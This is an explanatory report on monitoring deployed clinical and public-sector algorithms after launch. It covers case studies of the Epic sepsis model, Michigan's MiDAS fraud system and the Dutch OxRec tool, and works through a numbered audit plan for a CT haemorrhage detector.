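Labels would make the project much more informative. A hospital that scans 500 heads a month would see about 300 haemorrhages in 12 months, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points. Labeling all 6,000 scans would take one specialist about 300 hours. ECRI's laboratory tests could measure accuracy on cases with known answers, but they wouldn't include each hospital's mix of patients, scanners and staff.

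The project could also make incident reports more useful. ECRI's reporting network has begun to receive reports about AI, and the participating hospitals could supply the missing usage counts for each device, which are needed to calculate incident rates.

If hospitals with large technical teams are the most likely to volunteer, the dashboards will show little about hospitals without such teams, where problems may be harder to notice. ECRI could reduce this bias by recruiting some small and rural hospitals and paying for the staff time they need.

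### Who should monitor

Device makers mostly want to keep the current rules. AdvaMed, an industry group, told the FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could harm patient safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed prefers an approach based on each device's risk. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that locked models, which don't change on their own after sale, may not need post-market monitoring, but acknowledged that models that keep learning might need special measures.

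A risk-based approach is reasonable because a tool that measures bone length needs less attention than one that detects haemorrhages. The argument about locked models is much weaker, because a change in patients, scanners or medical practice can make even fixed software less accurate.

MDMA also points to existing rules on feedback, complaints and faulty products. These rules help only if companies follow them well, and even perfect complaint handling would miss errors that nobody noticed. RAPS reports that problems with complaint handling and feedback are among the most common that FDA inspectors record under the new quality system rules. That finding covers makers of all kinds of devices, so AI companies may do better or worse.

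The American Hospital Association wants vendors to monitor AI systems and has asked for standards that specify performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and what vendors must tell users. The American College of Surgeons also supports monitoring and wants vendors to do it, rather than surgeons and other clinicians.

The hospital association also suggested that a company with a detailed monitoring plan could get several uses of one product cleared with fewer applications. This would give companies a commercial reason to monitor. The FDA would have to be able to withdraw clearance for a use if the company didn't deliver the data, so that companies don't promise studies they never finish.

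Patients also wrote to the FDA about how AI errors affect them. Andrea Downing, who heads the patient advocacy group Light Collective, said that people experience these errors as extra visits, extra tests, confusion or distress. Ordinary performance figures rarely capture these burdens. Hospitals could measure some of them without labels, such as by counting follow-up appointments or surveying patients, but they would need labels to tell which appointments were unnecessary.

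### Who should pay, and what gets in the way

The cost of an audit per scan depends heavily on how many hospitals share it. If a specialist charges $250 an hour, a yearly audit of 2,780 scans costs about $35,000. Spread over all 120,000 scans that the detector's customers process in a year, that comes to 29 cents a scan. A hospital with 6,000 scans a year that paid for its own audit would spend almost $6 a scan.

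This is a reason to make the manufacturer pay for a shared audit, though hospitals would probably bear some of the cost through higher prices. The American Hospital Association says vendors have often passed on the FDA's application fees this way. It also suggests government grants and technical help for hospitals that can't afford monitoring.

To get access to outcomes, the manufacturer needs both money and contracts that specify which cases hospitals will label, how they will label them and when they will send the results. If a contract covers only installation and technical support, the manufacturer may receive complaints but no labels for cases without complaints.

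Privacy rules limit what hospitals can share, but an audit doesn't always require patient records to leave the hospital. Staff could label a random sample of scans and send the manufacturer four totals: correct flags, false flags, missed haemorrhages and scans correctly left unflagged. The manufacturer could calculate accuracy from these totals, but engineers would usually need to see at least some of the scans to explain the errors.

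The hardest obstacle to monitoring may be that organisations can be worse off if they find their own faults. A manufacturer that discovers its product's sensitivity has fallen may have to repair it, warn customers and file a report, while a competitor that never checks can keep advertising its old figures. A hospital pays the full cost of auditing its software, but every other customer benefits if the manufacturer fixes a problem the audit finds.

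Both problems would be smaller if every manufacturer of a given type of device had to publish the results of a labeled audit. An outside body such as ECRI could choose the sample, so companies couldn't select favourable cases. Hospitals would still have to provide the records, and the manufacturer could pay them for the work.

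## Systems whose errors went unnoticed

Organisations have used faulty systems for years while holding the records that would have revealed the faults. The best-known medical example is a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone outside its developer published a check of its accuracy.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, based on vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. The model had no FDA clearance. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) notes that many sepsis tools have operated as general decision-support software without FDA review.

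In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients at the university's hospital, Michigan Medicine, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019:

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
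| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model alerted staff to 18% of patients at Michigan Medicine but caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

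According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the patients the model missed still received antibiotics on time. Their doctors had recognised the illness without an alert, so they had little reason to notice that the model had missed it.

Epic's developers and the Michigan researchers disagreed over how to define sepsis. Epic's developers counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria close to those of two federal health agencies. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, Karandeep Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. He objected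 that Epic had built the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, even though clinicians also miss cases.

Michigan researchers later showed how much the timing matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same model in three ways on 77,582 stays:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
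|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital that monitored Epic's sepsis model using every score up to discharge would have reported an AUROC of 0.87, better than Epic's own figures. But many of those scores came after doctors had begun treatment, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. The model did no better than chance on scores from before any sign of treatment. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so alerts for randomly chosen patients would have been right about 5% of the time. The model also had less data at that stage, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

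Epic said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more patients. Michigan Medicine used the same threshold for its alerts, and it was within the range Epic recommended.

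Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, or one for every 38 alerts. These patients had sepsis, triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. According to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Epic also cited a Colorado study in which its model was more accurate than the hospital system's existing warning score.

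A fairly small labeled sample would have been enough to challenge Epic's figures sooner. With 100 cases of sepsis among about 1,430 stays, an AUROC of 0.63 has a margin of error of about 0.06, which is small enough to rule out 0.76. Michigan Medicine took in that many patients in about 12 days. A program could have applied the clinical criteria to existing records, so doctors would not have had to review each one. But the hospital would first have had to choose a definition of sepsis and decide which scores came early enough to be useful.

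Epic began developing a new sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data.

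The new version of the sepsis model is more accurate than the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

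Those figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises ignoring such early scores. The exclusion removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting those cases as missed would reduce the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study.

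**Which duty would apply today.** The FDA's 2024 order creating the device type for sepsis software includes a special control that requires the manufacturer to carry out a monitoring plan that "ensures regular assessment" of the device's performance in real use. The plan must include methods for detecting changes in performance and finding their causes, and procedures for telling users how well the device currently performs. The order does not specify how to obtain labels or how often to check performance.

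This duty also covers the Bayesian Health device, so AI CERTs was right that monitoring its performance is a formal requirement.

In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify for the exemption that covers some decision-support tools. The CITI Program, which provides research training, lists sepsis alerts among the functions that count as devices under the guidance. It is unclear what this means for older models that never went through FDA review. The guidance isn't binding, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the developer of an uncleared model has a monitoring plan.

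### Sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

Michigan Medicine paused the same model's alerts in April 2020, more than a year before the validation study appeared, after nurses reported that they were getting too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted alerts at Michigan and 23 other hospitals. The table gives daily averages for all 24 hospitals together, by time since each hospital's first COVID-19 case:

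| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day.

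The alert counts alone could not show whether those additional alerts were right, and the researchers did not measure accuracy. COVID-19 can cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis in 28% of hospital stays by infected patients at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022. If 12% of the alerts were right before the pandemic (114 of 953), that share would have fallen to 8% if all the additional alerts were false, or risen to 17% if 28% of them were right.

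The counts did show that staff had many more alerts to respond to when they were already under strain. Wong and colleagues also point out that many hospital responses to sepsis alerts were designed for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response. These were good reasons to pause the alerts without waiting for labels. Deciding when to switch them back on would be harder, because the hospital would need to know whether they were still accurate.

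A drift check could have given a warning a week earlier by tracking the share of patients with an alert instead of the number of alerts. The share was already above its normal range in the first week after the first COVID-19 case, while the number of alerts left its normal range a week later.

The FDA's special control for sepsis software would now require the manufacturer to look for the causes of such a change. Neither this rule nor the EU AI Act's monitoring duty for deployers sets a deadline for switching off a tool that overwhelms staff. The nurses' complaints got the tool switched off in under a month, because people notice the unwanted alerts they receive. During the same years, the model's missed cases prompted no similar reaction.

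### A health-needs algorithm that predicted cost

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use software to decide which patients should get extra help with complex health problems. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used system in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The developer had trained the system to predict each patient's future healthcare costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

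The system predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the same score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients. Removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to an estimated 46.5%.

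Two invented patients show why monitoring against cost would not have revealed the problem. Both have five chronic conditions, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $11,000:

| | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Prediction error | Offered extra help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patient | $12,500 | $12,500 | $0 | Yes |
| Black patient | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | No |

Both predictions are exactly right, so a monitoring report would show perfect accuracy overall and for each racial group. More labels wouldn't help, since every patient already has one. Drift checks would show no change, because spending on the two groups differed from the start.

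The researchers found the fault using records the hospital already held. Among patients with the same score, they compared diagnoses and test results, which measure illness more directly than bills do. The provider could have made the same comparison for a few thousand patients before launch. The study used data from 2013 to 2015 and appeared in 2019, so the fault probably lasted several years.

Current duties might not have led the provider to make that comparison. The FDA may not treat software that allocates places in a care programme as a medical device. In the EU, Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, so a public health service's version would probably count as high-risk. But a provider could declare the system's accuracy at predicting cost and then show every year that this accuracy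 had not fallen. A regulator would have to ask whether cost was an acceptable label for a system meant to find patients who needed help, and could base that question on the AI Act's requirement to examine training data for bias.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. It ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and judged cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. The state could demand a penalty of four times the amount it considered fraudulent and take the money from a person's wages and tax refunds.

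A later review, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives these results:

| Who decided | Fraud findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Many accounts give an error rate of 93% instead. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) explains that this figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The state auditor had found a similar rate, with fraud confirmed in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The error rate among appeals is probably higher than the rate among all cases, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal. Counting appeals also leaves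 out some errors, because the agency had not properly notified many of the accused and some missed the deadline to appeal.

Staff involvement reduced the error rate, but errors remained common. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an update on its review of those cases, that it had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wage information, which can make an honest claim look false. For example, someone who earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses the job appears to earn about $460 a week throughout, including the weeks on benefits.

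The agency could have found the fault almost immediately. The software was making about 1,800 findings a month on its own. In a random sample of 20, the agency could have expected to find 17 that were wrong, and almost certainly at least 12. But it did not systematically review its automatic findings until 2016, after it had stopped making them. In the meantime, the penalties brought in a large amount of money, which could easily have been mistaken for a sign that the system worked.

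Lawyers and advocates for the unemployed noticed a sharp rise in appeals and found that one accusation after another was false, according to a document published by the Maryland General Assembly. The agency stopped making automatic decisions under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement, which the people affected had waited nearly nine years for, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

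The FDA does not regulate systems like MiDAS, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply in Michigan. In the EU, an AI system that a public authority uses to grant or reclaim benefits is high-risk, so Article 72 would require its provider, which could be the agency itself, to monitor its performance. MiDAS might still fall outside the Act, which does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. An audit of 20 cases a month would have been just as valuable to the people MiDAS accused, whether or not the software counted as AI.

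### A Dutch probation tool with swapped formulas

OxRec estimates the risk that a suspect or convicted person will commit another offence. Dutch probation officers use algorithms like it when they advise prosecutors and judges. *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, February 2026) reports that formulas in the tool had been swapped, so it had never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the recommendations had misjudged the risk. According to Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, the tool also used variables that could lead to discrimination.

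The probation service had used OxRec since 2018, van Bruggen (2026) told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*. The service paused the tool after the report. The Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) wants to bring it back once the service has made all the improvements, because it thinks responsible use of the tool helps make advice efficient and consistent.

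Outcome labels would have revealed this fault slowly, because reoffending can take years to come to light. An engineer could have checked for it much sooner, without any outcomes, by calculating the scores of a few fictional people by hand from the original formulas before launch and comparing them with the tool's scores. If the swap changed about a quarter of the results, 20 varied test cases would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one wrong result.

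The AI Act treats some tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, but OxRec's status is uncertain. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use it as an example of how hard it is to distinguish traditional statistics from AI in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*. If the Act does cover OxRec, its provider and the probation service could have until August 2030 to comply, under the rule for older systems intended for public authorities. The fault could then have run for 12 years before any duty under Article 72 applied.

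### Who found the faults, and how

It is tempting to conclude that outsiders with outcome data find most such faults. The cases only partly support this:

| System | How long the fault lasted | Who found it | What revealed it | A quicker check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | About 3 years before publication | Researchers at a hospital that used it | Patient records | Two weeks of stays, scored against clinical criteria |
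| Sepsis alerts in the pandemic | 3 to 4 weeks at Michigan | Nurses | The number of alerts | The share of patients with an alert |
| Health-needs algorithm | Probably several years | Academic researchers | Diagnoses and test results | Comparing how sick patients with the same score were |
| MiDAS | 22 months | Lawyers and advocates | Successful appeals | 20 random findings |
| OxRec | 7 to 8 years | Government inspectors | Swapped formulas | A few scores calculated by hand |

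In all five cases, the people who reported the problems did not work for the developer, though the nurses and the sepsis researchers worked at a hospital that used the model. Finding the problems required outcome data in three cases: the sepsis validation, the health-needs algorithm and MiDAS. The nurses needed only to see that alerts had become unmanageable, and errors in formulas can be found without knowing who reoffended.

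In four of the five cases, the fault was there from the start, as many of the faults behind device recalls probably were. Drift checks would have been nearly useless for these four systems because they had no fault-free period to compare with. The surge in sepsis alerts was the only change over time and the only problem that staff noticed within weeks.

The effort needed to find the other faults varied widely. MiDAS was wrong so often that one clerk could have discovered the problem in a few days. Finding the sepsis model's fault required about 100 confirmed cases and an agreed definition of sepsis. For the health-needs algorithm, more data would hardly have helped until someone questioned the label. An organisation that collected more of the data it already used could have found the first two faults and missed the third.

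Each of these cases became public because somebody had access to the right records and a reason to look, such as a research project, a client facing a penalty or an inspection. The cases are therefore not a random sample of failures, since a system with similar errors would be missing from the table if nobody had both the access and a reason to look.

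## A monitoring plan worked through with numbers

A monitoring plan should give somebody the right records and a reason to look before anything goes wrong. The plan below is for the haemorrhage detector, which 20 hospitals each use on about 500 head scans a month. The manufacturer receives every scan and output, and can pay specialists to re-read some scans. It doesn't see patient records, but eight hospitals have agreed to share their radiology reports.

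The detector's assumed sensitivity and specificity of 90% are slightly below published averages. *Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification on CT Imaging* cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies with a pooled sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 94%.

### The five layers

| Layer | Frequency | Cases | Specialist time | What raises an alarm | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
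| Automatic checks | Daily | All scans, about 330 a day | None | An untested scanner version, more unreadable scans or an unusual flag rate | An engineer looks for the cause within one working day |
| Label-free estimate | Monthly | All 10,000 scans | None | Estimated prevalence below 3.7% or above 6.3% | An analyst checks the patient mix and the latest audit |
| Audit sample | Quarterly | 1,300 scans | 66 hours a quarter | Estimated sensitivity below 85% | Specialists label another 1,300 recent scans |
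| Shared radiology reports | Monthly | 4,000 reports | 3 hours a month | 30 or more confirmed misses in a month | Specialists re-read those scans and look for a common cause |
| Complaints | Continuous | About 6 usable reports a year | 2 hours each | A death or serious injury, or five reported misses in a quarter | The manufacturer investigates and files any required report |

Specialists would spend about 314 hours a year on this. At $250 an hour, that costs about $79,000, or 65 cents a scan, not counting engineers and analysts.

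The automatic checks compare each scanner's model and software version with a list of those the manufacturer has tested. They also track the share of scans from emergency departments. At each hospital, a program counts the flags among the latest 500 scans and raises an alarm if there are fewer than 39 or more than 101. These limits are four standard deviations from the expected 70. A CUSUM chart follows the monthly flag rate across all hospitals.

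The label-free estimate uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to calculate prevalence from the flag rate. Each result carries the note "assumes that sensitivity and specificity are still 90%". The manufacturer could also chart how often other models disagree with the detector. Fang and colleagues suggest that their five comparison models could track a product's performance over time, although they tested the models only on individual cases.

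For the audit, the manufacturer divides the quarter's 30,000 scans into three groups by score and draws a random sample from each. A typical result would be:

| Group | Scans | Labeled | Haemorrhages found | Scans each labeled scan represents | Estimated haemorrhages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,200 | 200 | 64 | 21 | 1,344 |
| Just below the threshold | 1,800 | 400 | 27 | 4.5 | 122 |
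| Other unflagged scans | 24,000 | 700 | 1 | 34 | 34 |

The estimated sensitivity is 1,344 / 1,500, or 90%, but the lower 95% confidence limit is only about 82%. This is mainly because one haemorrhage in the last group is compatible with up to about 160 in the whole group. If the next three quarters gave the same results, the lower limit for the full year would be about 87%.

The specialists read the scans without seeing the flags or the original reports. The FDA's draft guidance recommends that manufacturers describe similar blinding in their premarket studies. A second specialist checks every haemorrhage found on an unflagged scan, because wrongly recording one haemorrhage in the last group would add 34 false misses to the total.

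At the eight hospitals that share reports, a language model with the 5% error rates assumed earlier would mark about 190 reports of unflagged scans a month as describing a haemorrhage. A specialist checks those reports, at a minute each, and confirms about 19 misses. The count would reach a threshold of 30 by chance in only about 1% of months. Radiologists will overlook some of the detector's misses, which lowers the count, so the manufacturer should set the threshold from the counts in the first few months.

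With these settings, the flag-rate, prevalence, audit, report and complaint alarms would together produce about three false alarms every four years. Real but harmless changes would cause additional alarms.

### A scanner upgrade that cuts sensitivity to 80%

Suppose a scanner maker updates its image-processing software at all 20 hospitals on the first day of a quarter. The new images are smoother, and the detector gives faint bleeds lower scores. It now misses 100 haemorrhages a month instead of 50. Of the 50 extra misses, 40 score just below the threshold.

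The version check raises an alarm on the first day. The alarm shows that the manufacturer hasn't tested the detector on such images, but not that accuracy has fallen. Under the plan, specialists then label every scan from the next two weeks that scored just below the threshold. Labeling these roughly 300 scans takes about 15 hours. The specialists find about 37 haemorrhages, compared with about 19 expected if nothing had changed. By the third week, the manufacturer has good evidence of a fault, and the upgrade has caused about 35 additional misses.

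If the scanner maker hadn't changed the version number, the shared reports would probably give the first warning. The specialist would confirm about 38 misses in the first month instead of 19, and the count would have a 92% chance of reaching the alarm threshold. If radiologists overlooked 40% of the detector's misses, the expected count would be 23 instead of 11, and a threshold of 20 would give about a 75% chance of an alarm that month.

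The quarterly audit would have about a 95% chance of raising an alarm, but by then the upgrade would have caused 150 additional misses. The chance of an alarm would fall to about 85% if all the newly missed bleeds scored far below the threshold. If the upgrade happened halfway through the quarter, average sensitivity for the quarter would be 85%, and the first audit would have about a 50% chance of detecting the problem.

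The effect of an upgrade at only one hospital would be much harder to detect. It would add two or three misses a month and reduce overall sensitivity only from 90% to 89.5%. The version check would still raise an alarm, but the hospital has only about 25 haemorrhages a month to examine. The manufacturer should combine results from all hospitals that install the same version.

Once the manufacturer has confirmed the fault, it should warn the hospitals and decide what to do with the software. Switching it off would send the 400 haemorrhages a month that it still flags back to the ordinary queue. Lowering the threshold to include the scans just below it would catch 80 of the 100 misses and raise sensitivity to 96%, but would also add about 560 false flags a month. This is a reasonable temporary fix if radiologists can handle the extra flags.

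In the United States, changing the threshold might require a new FDA submission unless a predetermined change control plan covers it. *Logging and incident management*, guidance from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), lists other options for hospitals, including asking the supplier for an update, replacing the system and changing how staff work.

### A harmless change in patient mix

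Now suppose that the scanners stay the same, but hospitals send more outpatients and fewer emergency patients. Prevalence falls from 5% to 4.4%, or 438 haemorrhages a month. The detector still catches 90% of them and misses 44. It raises 1,350 flags a month, exactly as many as after the scanner upgrade:

| Evidence | Scanner upgrade | Change in patient mix |
|---|---|---|
| Daily data checks | New scanner version on the first day | Fewer emergency scans |
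| Flag rate across all hospitals | 13.5%, with an alarm in about the fifth month | 13.5%, with an alarm in about the fifth month |
| Label-free estimate of misses a month | 44 (true number: 100) | 44 (true number: 44) |
| Misses confirmed from reports in the first month | About 38 | About 17 |
| Audit estimate of sensitivity | About 80% | About 90% |
| Usable complaints in the first quarter | About 3 | About 1 |

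The label-free estimate does not distinguish between the two. Complaints don't help much either, because even after the upgrade, the chance of receiving five or more in the first quarter is only about 18%.

When the flag-rate alarm goes off, an analyst can see that hospitals are sending fewer emergency patients. This is a plausible explanation, but sensitivity could also have fallen at the same time. The plan should therefore require an audit of the latest labeled cases before anyone closes the alarm. If the audit shows no fall in sensitivity, the manufacturer can record the reason and make 13.5% the new expected flag rate. If the manufacturer reset the rate without an audit after the scanner upgrade, the flag rate produced by the fault would become the new baseline.

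### Comparing the plan with regulators' guidance

Regulators' guidance covers what a monitoring plan should contain in more detail than how many cases it needs. The *Post market monitoring guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, grew out of a trial of the AI Act's rules with companies. AESIA (2025) describes the guide as non-binding and plans to update it after the Digital Omnibus. It says the Spanish guides are meant to provide a basis for the Commission's own guidance.

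Under the Spanish guide, a monitoring plan should describe each task, its purpose, its frequency, the person responsible and how that person records or communicates the result. The haemorrhage plan should therefore name more of the people responsible. The manufacturer could make one engineer responsible for the daily checks and a statistician for the audit, and give its medical director the authority to warn hospitals.

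The guide's example ranges for acceptable performance would be dangerous to copy. Its range for recall, another name for sensitivity, is 80% to 100%, so the scanner fault would not trigger an alarm. Its range for accuracy is 85% to 100%, and a detector that missed every haemorrhage would still fall within it, because it would be right on 8,550 of 10,000 scans (85.5%). AESIA offers these ranges only as illustrations, and the manufacturer should base its limits on the performance it declared and the harm that errors could cause.

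AESIA also recommends keeping past results, because a system can decline steadily without falling below its minimum. In its example, accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2%, with a minimum of 98%. The haemorrhage audit could similarly give 90%, 88% and 86% in successive quarters without triggering an alarm. But each quarter's result has a margin of error of about 5 points, so this decline could easily be chance. Labeling the next quarter's sample early would be a sensible response.

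The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), separates continuous, often automated monitoring from structured studies of particular questions about safety or effectiveness. The haemorrhage plan includes both, with daily checks and quarterly audits. The draft also recommends setting thresholds in advance and, where feasible, measuring performance separately for relevant patient groups and sites. The plan sets its thresholds in advance but lacks the resources to measure performance separately at every hospital.

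IMDRF suggests investigating if clinicians frequently override a device, but scans and flags don't show what radiologists do. The eight hospitals that share reports could also send the time when a radiologist opened each scan. If radiologists no longer opened flagged scans sooner than other scans, the product would no longer serve its purpose, even if its flags were accurate.

### Matching evidence to claims and duties

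| Evidence | Statement it can support | EU duties it helps meet | FDA duties or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily data checks | "The inputs we check remain within the tested range" | AI Act Article 72, collecting relevant data | Draft guidance on monitoring inputs |
| Flag rates | "The share of scans flagged has stayed close to 14%" | Article 72, finding reasons to investigate | Draft guidance on detecting changes |
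| Label-free estimate | "If sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, prevalence is about 5%" | Article 9, identifying possible risks | Draft guidance on changes in prevalence |
| Four quarterly audits | "Average sensitivity across all hospitals was at least 85% last year" | Article 72, evaluating accuracy under Article 15; clinical follow-up under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) | Draft guidance on assessing performance |
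| Shared reports | "Confirmed misses have not risen sharply at the eight hospitals" | Article 72, using data from deployers; MDR surveillance | Draft guidance on detecting changes |
| Complaints | "We have investigated every missed haemorrhage reported to us" | MDR incident and trend reporting | Binding rules in Parts 803, 806 and 820 |

Only the complaints layer directly meets binding FDA duties, because this detector, unlike sepsis software, has no special control that requires a monitoring plan. Still, if a voluntary audit shows that sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the manufacturer has to decide whether it must report a malfunction.

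In the EU, the audit matters most because it is the only layer that estimates sensitivity across all hospitals from specialists' own readings.

A plan and its yearly results could truthfully include these sentences:

- "If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at all hospitals, we estimate that our audit has an 85% to 95% chance of detecting this in the first full quarter."
- "From this year's audits, we estimate that the software flagged 90% of haemorrhages, and we are 95% confident that the figure was at least 87%."
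- "We do not measure sensitivity separately at each hospital, so a fall at one hospital could go undetected."

The second sentence would be true only if the audits produced those results. It also describes an average for the year. If sensitivity were 90% for three quarters and 80% in the fourth, the yearly average would still be 87.5%, so the manufacturer should publish the quarterly estimates too.

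The evidence would not support these two:

- "Continuous monitoring ensures that the software maintains a sensitivity of 90%." The continuous checks don't measure sensitivity, and even a year of audits shows only that it was probably at least 87%.
- "No hospital has reported a missed haemorrhage this quarter, so the software is performing as declared." The manufacturer expects only about one usable report for every 100 misses, so a quarter without any is quite likely even when the software misses 150 haemorrhages.

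Metric names also need care. One of AESIA's examples describes a promotion tool as having "96% accuracy" because 96 of every 100 employees it recommended deserved promotion. That figure is the positive predictive value, which, as AESIA warns, leaves out mistakes about employees the tool didn't recommend. A manufacturer that used "accuracy" this way for the haemorrhage detector would leave out every missed haemorrhage.

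### When the plan cannot support a required claim

Suppose a regulator asks the manufacturer to show that sensitivity is at least 85% in patients who have had brain surgery. These patients account for 10% of scans, or 12,000 a year. The ordinary audit would include about 130 of their scans a quarter, which is far too few to show this.

The manufacturer could buy more labels. If haemorrhages and scores follow the same pattern in this group as in others, specialists could label 400 flagged scans, all 720 scans that scored just below the threshold in a year, and 1,800 of the rest. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the lower confidence limit would typically be about 87%. The work would take 146 hours and cost $36,500, almost half the cost of the existing plan. This is worth paying for if the software often prioritises such patients, but the manufacturer couldn't do the same for dozens of groups.

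It could also use contracts to get more outcome data. If all 20 hospitals shared their reports, a fall in sensitivity to 80% at every hospital would probably become visible in about two weeks instead of a month.

*Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025) describes a project in Oslo in which hospital staff provided labels during ordinary work. They sent scans from six CT scanners to a shared platform, and when the software detected a haemorrhage, clinicians recorded its type. Labels collected only after a detection can't reveal misses, so a monitoring contract should also require hospitals to label a random sample of unflagged scans and return the results by a set deadline.

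If the manufacturer can't afford to collect either labels or outcomes, it could narrow the intended use to exclude patients who have had brain surgery. This avoids an unsupported claim, but those patients would lose any benefit from earlier reading. At a prevalence of 5%, they have about 50 haemorrhages a month, of which the detector might have flagged 45. The manufacturer would also need a way to identify these patients, since hospitals might otherwise keep running their scans through the software.

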